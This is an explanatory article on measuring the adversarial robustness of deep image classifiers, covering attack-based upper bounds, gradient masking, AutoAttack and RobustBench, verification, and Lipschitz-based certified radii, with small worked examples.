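# Measuring the robustness of deep neural networks, and why depth makes it hard

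## What a robustness measure reports, and where depth enters

A neural network's robustness is how well its answer withstands changes to its input. Research on robustness grew quickly after about 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier name the wrong object. They called the altered images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces attacks on learned classifiers back to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the messages. Researchers later began to search for the smallest change that would fool a classifier.

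The natural measure of robustness is the smallest distance an input must move before the network's answer changes. Nobody can usually compute this distance exactly for a deep network, so most published robustness figures are substitutes for it. A figure may be a distance at which someone has found an input that changes the answer, a distance within which someone has proved that no such input exists, or an estimate backed by neither an example nor a proof. These substitutes support different conclusions, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge the network.

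### Layers, margins and distances

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the 784 grey values of an image from MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), and returns one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. In symbols, with z₀ = x as the input, layer i computes

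ẑᵢ = Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, then zᵢ = max(0, ẑᵢ),

where Wᵢ holds the weights and bᵢ the constants. The last layer omits the ReLU and returns the scores f(x). Depth is the number of layers an input passes through on the way. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, fit the same description, since one can rewrite every convolutional layer as an ordinary one with many zero weights. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, rely on this to treat both kinds together.

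The ReLUs make the problem hard. Without them, the layers would reduce to a single linear function, and computing the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer would take one division per rival class.

To follow an answer as the input moves, it helps to look at the margin, the score of the chosen class c minus the score of a rival class t:

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x).

The answer stays the same as long as its margin over every rival is positive, and flips when any of those margins reaches zero. A tie counts as a flip here, which simplifies the arithmetic without changing any distance.

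The size of a change to an input depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2, while turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in both. Serban and colleagues regard the choice of metric as an open question, and differences in that choice are one reason published rankings of networks conflict.

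With these pieces in place the central quantity has a short definition. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from an input x₀ and a change δ, call x₀ + δ an adversarial example if the network classifies it differently from x₀, and define the minimum adversarial distortion as the smallest size of any such change:

Δ_min(x₀) = min { ‖δ‖ : the class of x₀ + δ differs from the class of x₀ }.

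The minimum distortion is specific to one input, one norm and one network. A targeted version measures the smallest change that produces a particular wrong class, so it is always at least as large. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the minimum distortion as the "ground truth" that a security analyst wants, and contrasts it with the output of most verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute a stated property of a network. Most verifiers answer yes or no at one radius that the user supplies. To find the minimum distortion, the user has to repeat the query at different radii and narrow down where the answer changes.

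Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* and report the largest radius that passed, which they call the critical ε. In theory the critical ε is indistinguishable from the minimum distortion, but in practice the two differ by at least one step of the grid of radii, and by more whenever a query runs out of time or memory.

### What each kind of number entitles a reader to conclude

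An upper bound on the minimum distortion comes from an adversarial example, an altered input that the network misclassifies. The minimum distortion can be no larger than the distance between this example and the original input. Anyone with a copy of the network can check the misclassification by running the network once on the example. The bound doesn't rule out smaller adversarial changes, and a better search might find one at half the distance.

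A lower bound, or certified radius, comes with a proof that no adversarial example exists within it, whatever method an attacker uses. The proof does not establish what happens beyond that radius. If an input has a certified radius of 0.02, the network's prediction may change under a slightly larger perturbation, or it may withstand perturbations ten times as large that the proof technique could not handle. A valid lower bound can also be uninformative, since zero is always valid.

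The true value lies between the two bounds, which can be far apart. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, computed both bounds for ten MNIST images on networks with several kinds of training. For networks trained in the ordinary way or on adversarial examples, the proved radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which a standard attack succeeded. It is unclear from the gap alone whether the attack missed closer adversarial examples, the proved radius was smaller than it could have been, or both.

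An estimate is a number meant to be close to the minimum distortion or one of its bounds, with no proof that it is. The best known is the CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues, which samples points around the input. An estimate may be too high or too low, so it doesn't prove that a perturbation of that size can change the network's output, or that all smaller ones leave it unchanged. How much to trust an estimate depends on how often the method has been accurate in cases where its results could be checked.

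### From one input to a test set

People who compare networks usually want one figure for a whole test set. Robust accuracy at a radius is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change up to that radius. Certified accuracy is the share for which somebody has proved this. Both can be calculated from the per-input distances, as an example with five invented test inputs shows.

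| Input | Proved safe up to | True minimum distortion | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| E | wrong from the start | wrong from the start | wrong from the start |

At radius 0.1, only C and D have true distances greater than the radius, so robust accuracy is two in five, or 40%. Only D has a proof that covers that radius, so certified accuracy is 20%. An evaluator who relied on the attack alone would also count B as robust and report 60%. Certified accuracy never exceeds robust accuracy, which never exceeds the accuracy measured under a particular attack.

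In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues describe the relation using a distribution. They plot the share of inputs whose critical ε lies below each radius, and robust accuracy at that radius is one minus the height of the curve. The curve therefore gives robust accuracy at every radius, of which a single reported robust accuracy is one point. The mean distance, another common summary, does not show how the distances are spread. For the four correctly classified inputs in the table, the mean is 0.12, and three of the four distances lie below it.

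Definitions also differ between papers. Bosman and colleagues note that some authors leave misclassified inputs out of the count, which would raise the robust accuracy in the table from 40% to 50% for the same network. Kielhöfer and colleagues list "certified accuracy" as a synonym for robust accuracy, but the two are equal only when the proofs settle every input.

For real networks, the upper bound on robust accuracy from an attack often differs from the lower bound that a verifier proves. Xiao and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. It classified 98.94% of unaltered images correctly, and 95.12% under a strong attack. Their verifier, limited to 120 seconds per image, proved the network robust on 91.58% of images, so the network's robust accuracy lies between 91.58% and 95.12%. The verifier was complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer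 given enough time, so some of the gap may be due to the time limit.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. Its first layer has two ReLU neurons; one receives x1 + x2 and the other x1 − x2. The score of class A is the sum of their outputs, and the score of class B is always 0.5. The margin of A over B is then

g(x) = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) − 0.5.

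At the input (1, 0) both neurons output 1, the margin is 1.5, and the answer is A. The task is to find the minimum ℓ∞ adversarial distortion at this input.

A ReLU never outputs less than it receives. The two outputs therefore sum to at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), in which x2 cancels and leaves 2·x1. If neither input value moves by more than ε, then x1 is at least 1 − ε, and so

g(x) ≥ 2(1 − ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 2ε.

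This stays positive for every ε below 0.75, which proves that no adversarial example lies closer than that. The inequality also has no slack, since for any ε up to 1 the point (1 − ε, 0) attains it. At ε = 0.75 that point is (0.25, 0). Each neuron outputs 0.25 there, the two classes tie at 0.5, and the smallest further step to the left turns the answer to B. The inequality supplies a lower bound of 0.75, the point supplies an upper bound of 0.75, and where the two meet the distance is exact. (In the ℓ2 norm it is 0.75 as well, because the shortest route changes x1 alone.)

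The argument worked because both neurons happened to enter the margin with positive weight, so the same inequality applied to both. If one had had a negative weight, the proof would have needed an upper bound on its output instead of a lower bound, and x2 would not have cancelled. A method that works for any ReLU network has to go through cases, and this example is small enough to show how.

Up to radius 0.5 neither neuron can receive a negative value. At radius 0.4, for instance, both receive something between 0.2 and 1.8. Xiao and colleagues call such a ReLU stable, because it stays on, or stays off, for every input in the set being checked. With both stable, the network is simply linear inside the square. Beyond 0.5 each neuron may be on or off, so both are unstable, and at radius 0.75 there are four combinations to examine:

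- With both on, the margin is 2·x1 − 0.5, and its smallest value in the square is 0.
- With only one on, the margin is x1 + |x2| − 0.5. Since |x2| must then be at least x1, and x1 at least 0.25, the smallest value is again 0. This covers two of the four combinations.
- With both off the margin would be −0.5, but that would require x1 ≤ 0, which the square excludes.

The answer is the same 0.75, and the method no longer depends on spotting a cancellation.

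### Why the calculation does not scale

Each unstable neuron doubles the number of combinations. Twenty give about a million, and sixty give about 10^18. At a billion combinations per second, a computer would need more than thirty years to check that many. Networks of practical interest have far more unstable neurons. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) mention a network with three intermediate layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Even 800 give a number of combinations that is 241 digits long. Good verifiers discard most combinations in bulk, but Zhou and colleagues show that in the worst case, the work of any exact method that separates the on and off states still doubles with each unstable neuron. The general problem is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) restates.

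The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the radius as well as on the network. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes how every ReLU is stable at radius zero and how the number of unstable ones rises in steps as the radius increases, quickly in large networks. The two-neuron example has a single step, from none to two, at 0.5. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all of them unstable.

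Depth does more than add neurons, because each layer acts on the output of the previous one. In the first layer, a neuron switches on at a flat boundary in the input space, which is a line in two dimensions. In later layers, the boundary bends wherever it meets an earlier neuron's boundary, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Whether a neuron in the fifth layer is unstable depends on everything the fourth layer can output, and determining that exactly is the same kind of problem as the original one.

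Verifiers therefore work with approximate ranges for each neuron, and the errors compound from layer to layer. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an input z lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes z + 2, another computes 2 − z, and the next layer adds them. The sum is always 4. A program that records only the range of each neuron, 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, gives the sum a range of 3 to 5 because it doesn't track that the two neurons move in opposite directions. The next layer inherits a range that is too wide and widens it further. An inflated range can also make a stable neuron look unstable, and each such mistake doubles the apparent number of combinations. In their MNIST networks, an improved version of this range arithmetic overcounted unstable ReLUs by less than 0.4% in the first two layers and by up to 36.8% in the third. The plain version overcounted by 128.5% in the third layer.

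Many combinations of on and off never occur for any input, like the fourth case in the example. The largest possible number of combinations grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number in a randomly initialised network is at most roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, regardless of depth. They then trained networks on MNIST and counted the combinations that occur on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons, and changed little during training.

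That is far below 2^60, but the slices had only two dimensions, and MNIST images have 784. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound reverts to 2 to the power of the number of neurons, so the exact distance may still be hard to find. The result does suggest that depth alone does not make the number of cases explode in typical networks; the dimension of the input matters at least as much.

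### What a comprehensive and comparable measure would need

Weng and colleagues looked for a "comprehensive and attack-agnostic" measure of robustness. Their aims imply three requirements, and comparing networks adds a fourth.

A robustness measure should be independent of the attack used to test the network. A figure obtained by attacking a network depends on both the network and the attack, so it can improve merely because the evaluator searched badly for adversarial examples. Weng and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, in which developers retrain a network on adversarial examples generated by some attack. The retrained network may do well against that attack and remain vulnerable to another.

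*Validity for any architecture.* Some lower bounds require only the network's weights and little computation. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that these bounds tend either to be loose, sometimes close to zero, or to apply only to networks with one or two hidden layers. A measure that applies only to shallow networks cannot be used to compare their robustness with that of deep ones.

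A robustness measure must also be feasible to compute. The minimum distortion is not, although it meets every other demand once the norm and the inputs are fixed. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification needed too much computation to give dependable distributions, even for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They also note that networks can have billions of trainable parameters, more than current verifiers can handle.

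A robustness measure should mean the same thing for two different networks, and the raw margin fails this requirement. Multiplying the final scores of the two-neuron network by ten raises the margin at (1, 0) from 1.5 to 15, yet every answer stays the same and the distance is still 0.75. This rescaling changes neither distances nor robust accuracy at a single radius. However, two networks may have the same robust accuracy at the chosen radius even though the inputs that pass do so narrowly in one and comfortably in the other. Bosman and colleagues press this objection.

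Bounds are harder to compare, because their slack varies from network to network. Xiao and colleagues trained two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and tested them at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 3% of the range of a pixel. They trained the second with an added term that rewards stable ReLUs. Certified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. They attribute the rise in certified accuracy mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish many more proofs within its limit of two minutes per image. The first network's robust accuracy lies between 7.09% and 31.28% and the second's between 20.27% and 26.78%, so either could be the more robust.

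## Finding an upper bound by attacking the network

An attack searches for an adversarial example, and the distortion of any example it finds is an upper bound on the minimum distortion. It starts at or near the original input and alters the input until the network's answer changes or the attack reaches its step limit.

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, which is the rate at which a chosen quantity changes as each input value changes. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count one forward and one backward pass for each step of their attack. The computation per step therefore grows only roughly in proportion to depth, so attacks work on networks far too large for their robustness to be computed exactly.

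An attacker needs the network's weights to compute a gradient. Researchers call the setting where the attacker has them white-box. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Gradient steps suit images because pixel values can change by any small amount. Attacks on language models have to search differently because words can't be changed this way.

### One step and many steps

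The attacker first chooses a loss L, a number that is high when the network does badly on the correct class. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The network computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A simpler loss is the negative of the margin.

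The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x₀ + ε · sign(∇L(x₀)).

The fast gradient sign method moves every input value by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast and was not expected to find the smallest change.

In the two-neuron network, the attack still finds the smallest change. At (1, 0) both neurons are on and the margin is 2·x1 − 0.5, which depends only on x1, so the step lowers x1 by ε and leaves x2 unchanged. The margin becomes 1.5 − 2ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.75, which is the exact distance. The attack alone doesn't show that the bound is exact.

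A failed attack proves nothing about the distance. Suppose the attacker instead lowers both inputs by the same amount t, moving to the point (1 − t, −t). The neuron that receives x1 − x2 still gets 1. The other neuron's input falls to zero at t = 0.5, and the neuron is off after that. The margin drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and stays there however large t becomes. An evaluator who tried only this direction would report that the network withstands changes of any size, when a change of 0.75 is enough to flip it.

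One step is rarely enough in a deep network, because ReLUs switch on and off along the way and the gradient at the start soon goes out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P_S( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ).

Here η is the step size, and S is the set of inputs that are within ε of the original and have valid pixel values. P_S maps any point outside S to the nearest point in S, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each value to its permitted range. The attacker uses the sign of the gradient only in the ℓ∞ version, and steps along the gradient itself for ℓ2.

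Attackers often start PGD from a random point in S. Suppose the radius is 0.8, the step size is 0.1, and the random start is (0.4, −0.6), which lies on the useless diagonal.

| Step | Point | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.3) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.1 |

Only one neuron is active at the start, and the gradient there points off the diagonal, towards lower x1 and higher x2. At the third step x1 would fall to 0.1, outside the permitted square, so the projection holds it at 0.2 while x2 keeps moving. The network's answer then changes, so the minimum distortion is at most 0.8.

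### Searching for the smallest change

PGD, like most verifiers, tests one radius at a time. Carlini and Wagner built an attack that looks for the smallest change directly. For a target class t, its ℓ2 version minimises

‖x′ − x₀‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( 0, highest score among the other classes − score of t ).

The left-hand term keeps the change small. The right-hand term is positive until t has the highest score and zero afterwards. The constant c sets the trade-off between the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays near the original input and never reaches an adversarial example. The attack therefore runs many times and finds c by binary search, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes. The attack also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, so that every value of w gives a pixel between 0 and 1.

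The two-neuron network shows the effect of c. If the target is B and the attack lowers x1 by δ, it minimises δ² + c(1.5 − 2δ) as long as the margin, 1.5 − 2δ, is positive. This expression is lowest at δ = c. With c = 0.5, the search settles at (0.5, 0), where the margin is 0.5 and the network still outputs A. Once c reaches 0.75, the search settles at (0.25, 0), which is at the exact distance.

The search succeeds there because the quantity is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. The corresponding surface for a deep network does not have this shape, as Serban and colleagues note, so a search can stop in a dip that is not the lowest and give a bound that is too high.

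Carlini and Wagner used their attacks on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities a first network produces and divides the scores by a constant during training. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) attributes this success to the new attacks' loss, which uses the raw scores, whereas earlier attacks used the softmax and the cross-entropy.

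### Gradient masking

The choice of loss can matter that much because of rounding. Multiplying every score in the two-neuron network by 100 doesn't change its answers or distances. At (1, 0) the scores become 200 for A and 50 for B, and the softmax gives A a probability p about 10⁻⁶⁵ below 1, which a computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is (p − 1) times the gradient of A's score (B's score is constant), so the computer returns zero. PGD started at (1, 0) therefore never moves and fails at every radius.

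Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradients are useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples are as close as ever. Gradient masking inflates any robustness estimate that relies on gradients, including sampled scores such as CLEVER. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD on the cross-entropy barely lowered its accuracy until they divided its logits by a constant. Without that rescaling, even their improved version of PGD on the cross-entropy only reduced accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67% at a radius of 0.031. Other attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

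In the best-known study of the problem, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without proof. Of the seven that relied on masked gradients, they broke six completely and one partially. They also sorted the causes of the masking into three types.

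*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because some operation has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. The defence's developers had measured 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

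*Random gradients* come from defences that randomise the network or its input, so a gradient computed for one random draw is of little use against the next. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and kept 32.8% accuracy under its developers' strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws and reduced the accuracy to zero.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* are too small or too large to use. This is the only form that depth alone can cause. The gradient at the input is a product of one factor per layer, so if every layer halves it, fifty layers shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and if every layer doubles it, it grows by the same factor. Ordinary layers don't cause the other forms, because shattered gradients require an operation with a missing or misleading derivative, and random gradients require a source of randomness.

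In the cases that Athalye and colleagues found, the defence added the depth. PixelDefend uses a second network to move a suspect image, in repeated steps, towards something more typical before the classifier sees it. These steps amount to an extremely deep network when written out as a single computation. PixelDefend's developers had dismissed a direct attack partly because the gradients would vanish, and claimed 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues skipped the long chain of steps when computing the gradient and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

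Vanishing gradients are less of a problem for attacks on ordinary deep classifiers than the arithmetic suggests. Training uses the same backward pass, so a network whose gradients vanished altogether would have been hard to train. An ℓ∞ attack also uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny entry works as well as a large one unless it rounds to zero.

### Warning signs

Masking often shows up as results that should be impossible if the attack were working. Athalye and colleagues list five:

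- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps. The longer search should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still leaves some answers intact. Such an attack could replace the whole image with one from another class.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
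- A much larger radius does not raise the attack's success rate.

Some of these signs were visible in the papers that introduced the defences. With adversarial training added, thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% under adversarial examples made for another network. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its white-box accuracy from 80% to 30%, below the 47% they recorded for adversarial training alone. They caution that the list of signs may not cover every case, so a network that shows none of them may still have masked gradients.

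The signs also appear in more recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked a 20-layer network and allowed every pixel to change by its full range, so accuracy should have fallen to zero. All the repeated-step attacks on the cross-entropy left some accuracy, 16% in one case, although the single-step attack reached zero in one setting.

### A fixed set of attacks

Athalye and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence. Tailoring gives tighter bounds, but it makes networks hard to compare, since one score may come from a month of expert effort and another from a badly tuned run of PGD. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that every network would face the same attacks with the same settings. It has four components:

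- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and it resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio guards against masking by large scores. This loss divides the margin over the strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with the sign reversed. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
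- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. It uses the gradients of the scores themselves and often works where masking defeats PGD.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and uses no gradients at all.

Each of the four attacks runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Using several attacks helps because attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, the ratio-based attack left 29.73% accuracy and the boundary attack 29.10%, but the four together left 26.93%.

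Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. None of its attacks was reliable alone. For example, one network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with the ratio-based loss.

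AutoAttack can also come close to the true value. On an MNIST network trained so that its robustness could be proved, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% at a radius of 0.3. A verifier had proved a lower bound of 93.32%, so the attack overstated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. This check is rarely possible for networks trained without proofs in mind.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks models using AutoAttack. The ℓ∞ radius is fixed at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the evaluations themselves rather than rely on developers' figures. The listed figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

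The leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients are mostly zero, networks with a random component, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These exclusions closely match the three forms of masking. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard attack handles them reliably. The ranking therefore doesn't cover these networks.

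In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, the leading network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. It was published in 2024, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. No network in the table was published after 2024, so the leader probably did not change in 2025. The leader in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The adversarially trained network that had 47% in the 2018 study now has 44.04%. In the CIFAR-100 table from the same month, the leader is a network published in 2023, with a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

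AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticisms that its altered images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability doesn't affect the bound, because an adversarial example inside the radius counts even if a detector would notice it. The dependence on resolution could distort comparisons on ImageNet, where networks take images of different sizes.

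### Where AutoAttack was too generous

RobustBench lists both the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy found by any evaluation. For most entries, the two agree to within 0.1 percentage points. The exceptions include four networks built by adding a component to another network on the leaderboard, so their results can be compared with and without that component.

| Addition and dataset | Original network, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
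|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse is an operation that developers insert into a trained network to filter small variations in its internal values. Under AutoAttack it appears to help all three networks. Evaluators then attacked it using Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, the remedy that Athalye and colleagues had used for shattered gradients. Each network then scored slightly lower than its original. The neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation, appeared to add almost five points, but its score fell by seven points when evaluators found adversarial examples on the original network and reused them.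 In all four rows the apparent gain came from the attack's failure, although the original networks have not all been attacked with equal effort, and the small differences could still change.

The largest relative error concerns a network with the k-winners-take-all activation function. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. Square Attack had beaten AutoAttack's gradient-based components by more than ten points on this network, which is the black-box warning sign. Croce and colleagues responded by adding a flag to AutoAttack that is raised whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other components. The April 2026 tables flag this network and the neural ODE, but none of the three MeanSparse entries. The flag is not raised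 when all four components miss the same adversarial examples.

Finding such cases still takes someone who studies the defence and designs an attack for it. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit these evaluations. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models could do this work by asking agents built on models from 2024 and early 2025 to break published defences. Four of the agents cut one defence's accuracy from 92.7% to below 1%. Three agents' attacks on another defence ran but left its accuracy at 80.0%, the same as on unaltered images.

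## Computing a lower bound from Lipschitz constants

A lower bound on robustness has to hold for every input change up to a given size, and the simplest way to get one is to bound how fast the margin can fall.

That limit is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, the smallest number L such that

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. Suppose g(x₀) is positive, and take any change δ smaller than g(x₀)/L. Then

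g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L · ‖δ‖ > 0,

so the rival class cannot catch up. Repeating this for every rival and keeping the smallest ratio gives a certified radius. Any number larger than L also satisfies the first inequality, so an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant still gives a valid lower bound on the minimum distortion, only a smaller one.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a guarantee of this kind for differentiable classifiers and worked out a closed form for networks with one hidden layer. Weng et al. (2018) extended the guarantee to functions with kinks, including ReLU networks of any depth. Using the guarantee still requires finding L, and depth makes that hard.

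Where the margin is smooth, its steepest rate of change is a norm of its gradient. For ℓ2 changes, this norm is the gradient's ordinary length. For ℓ∞ changes, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker can change every input value at once, each in its worst direction. In the two-neuron network, the gradient is (2, 0) with both neurons on, (1, 1) or (1, −1) with one on, and (0, 0) with both off. The largest sum of absolute values is 2, so L is 2. The certified radius at (1, 0) is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, which equals the exact distance.

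Even the exact constant often gives less than that. At (−1, 0), the same network predicts B with a margin of 0.5, and the nearest tie is 0.75 away, at (−0.25, 0.75). The theorem certifies only 0.5/2 = 0.25 because it allows for the margin falling at the maximum rate from the start. Both neurons are off near this input, so the margin stays constant until the input has changed by 0.5.

A local Lipschitz constant can tighten the bound. If L is valid only within a distance R of the input, the certified radius is the smaller of g(x₀)/L and R. Within 0.5 of (−1, 0) the local constant is zero, so the certified radius is the full 0.5. A larger region contains points where a neuron is on, so the local constant returns to 2 and the certified radius to 0.25.

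### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The oldest way to bound L for a deep network comes from Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in the work that introduced adversarial examples. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor a, and the next by at most b, the two together stretch them by at most ab. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, give the short proof. A ReLU never increases a difference between two numbers, so it contributes a factor of 1, and

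L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. For the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest row sum of absolute weights. For the ℓ2 norm, it is the spectral norm, which standard software computes quickly.

Other activation functions need their own factors. Earlier authors gave a constant of 1 for both the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and the softmax. Luo and colleagues correct these to 1/4 and 1/2. Using 1 for the sigmoid is still valid, but over 20 layers it inflates the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of 4²⁰, about a trillion.

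For the two-neuron network in ℓ∞, the absolute values of the weights in each row of the first layer sum to 2, as do those of the two output weights. The product is 4, so the certified radius is 1.5/4 = 0.375, half the exact distance.

The bound is half the true value because multiplying the norms combines two worst cases that no single change to the input can produce together. To change the first neuron's input by 2ε, an attacker must move x1 and x2 in the same direction, which leaves x1 − x2 unchanged. But the second layer reaches its factor of 2 only if both neurons change by the full amount. In ℓ2 both factors are √2, so their product is 2 and the bound happens to be exact.

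### How depth loosens the product

A layer with two inputs and two neurons can have the weights (1/√2)[[1, 1], [1, −1]] and biases large enough to keep both ReLUs active near the input of interest. It maps (x1, x2) to ((x1 + x2)/√2, (x1 − x2)/√2) plus a constant. A second layer of the same kind maps this back to (x1, x2) plus another constant. After 20 such layers, the output near that input is the input plus a constant, so the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

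The absolute weights in each row sum to √2, so the product bound is (√2)²⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the margin is the first output value, an evaluator using this bound would certify about a thousandth of the true distance, and every two additional layers would halve the certified distance.

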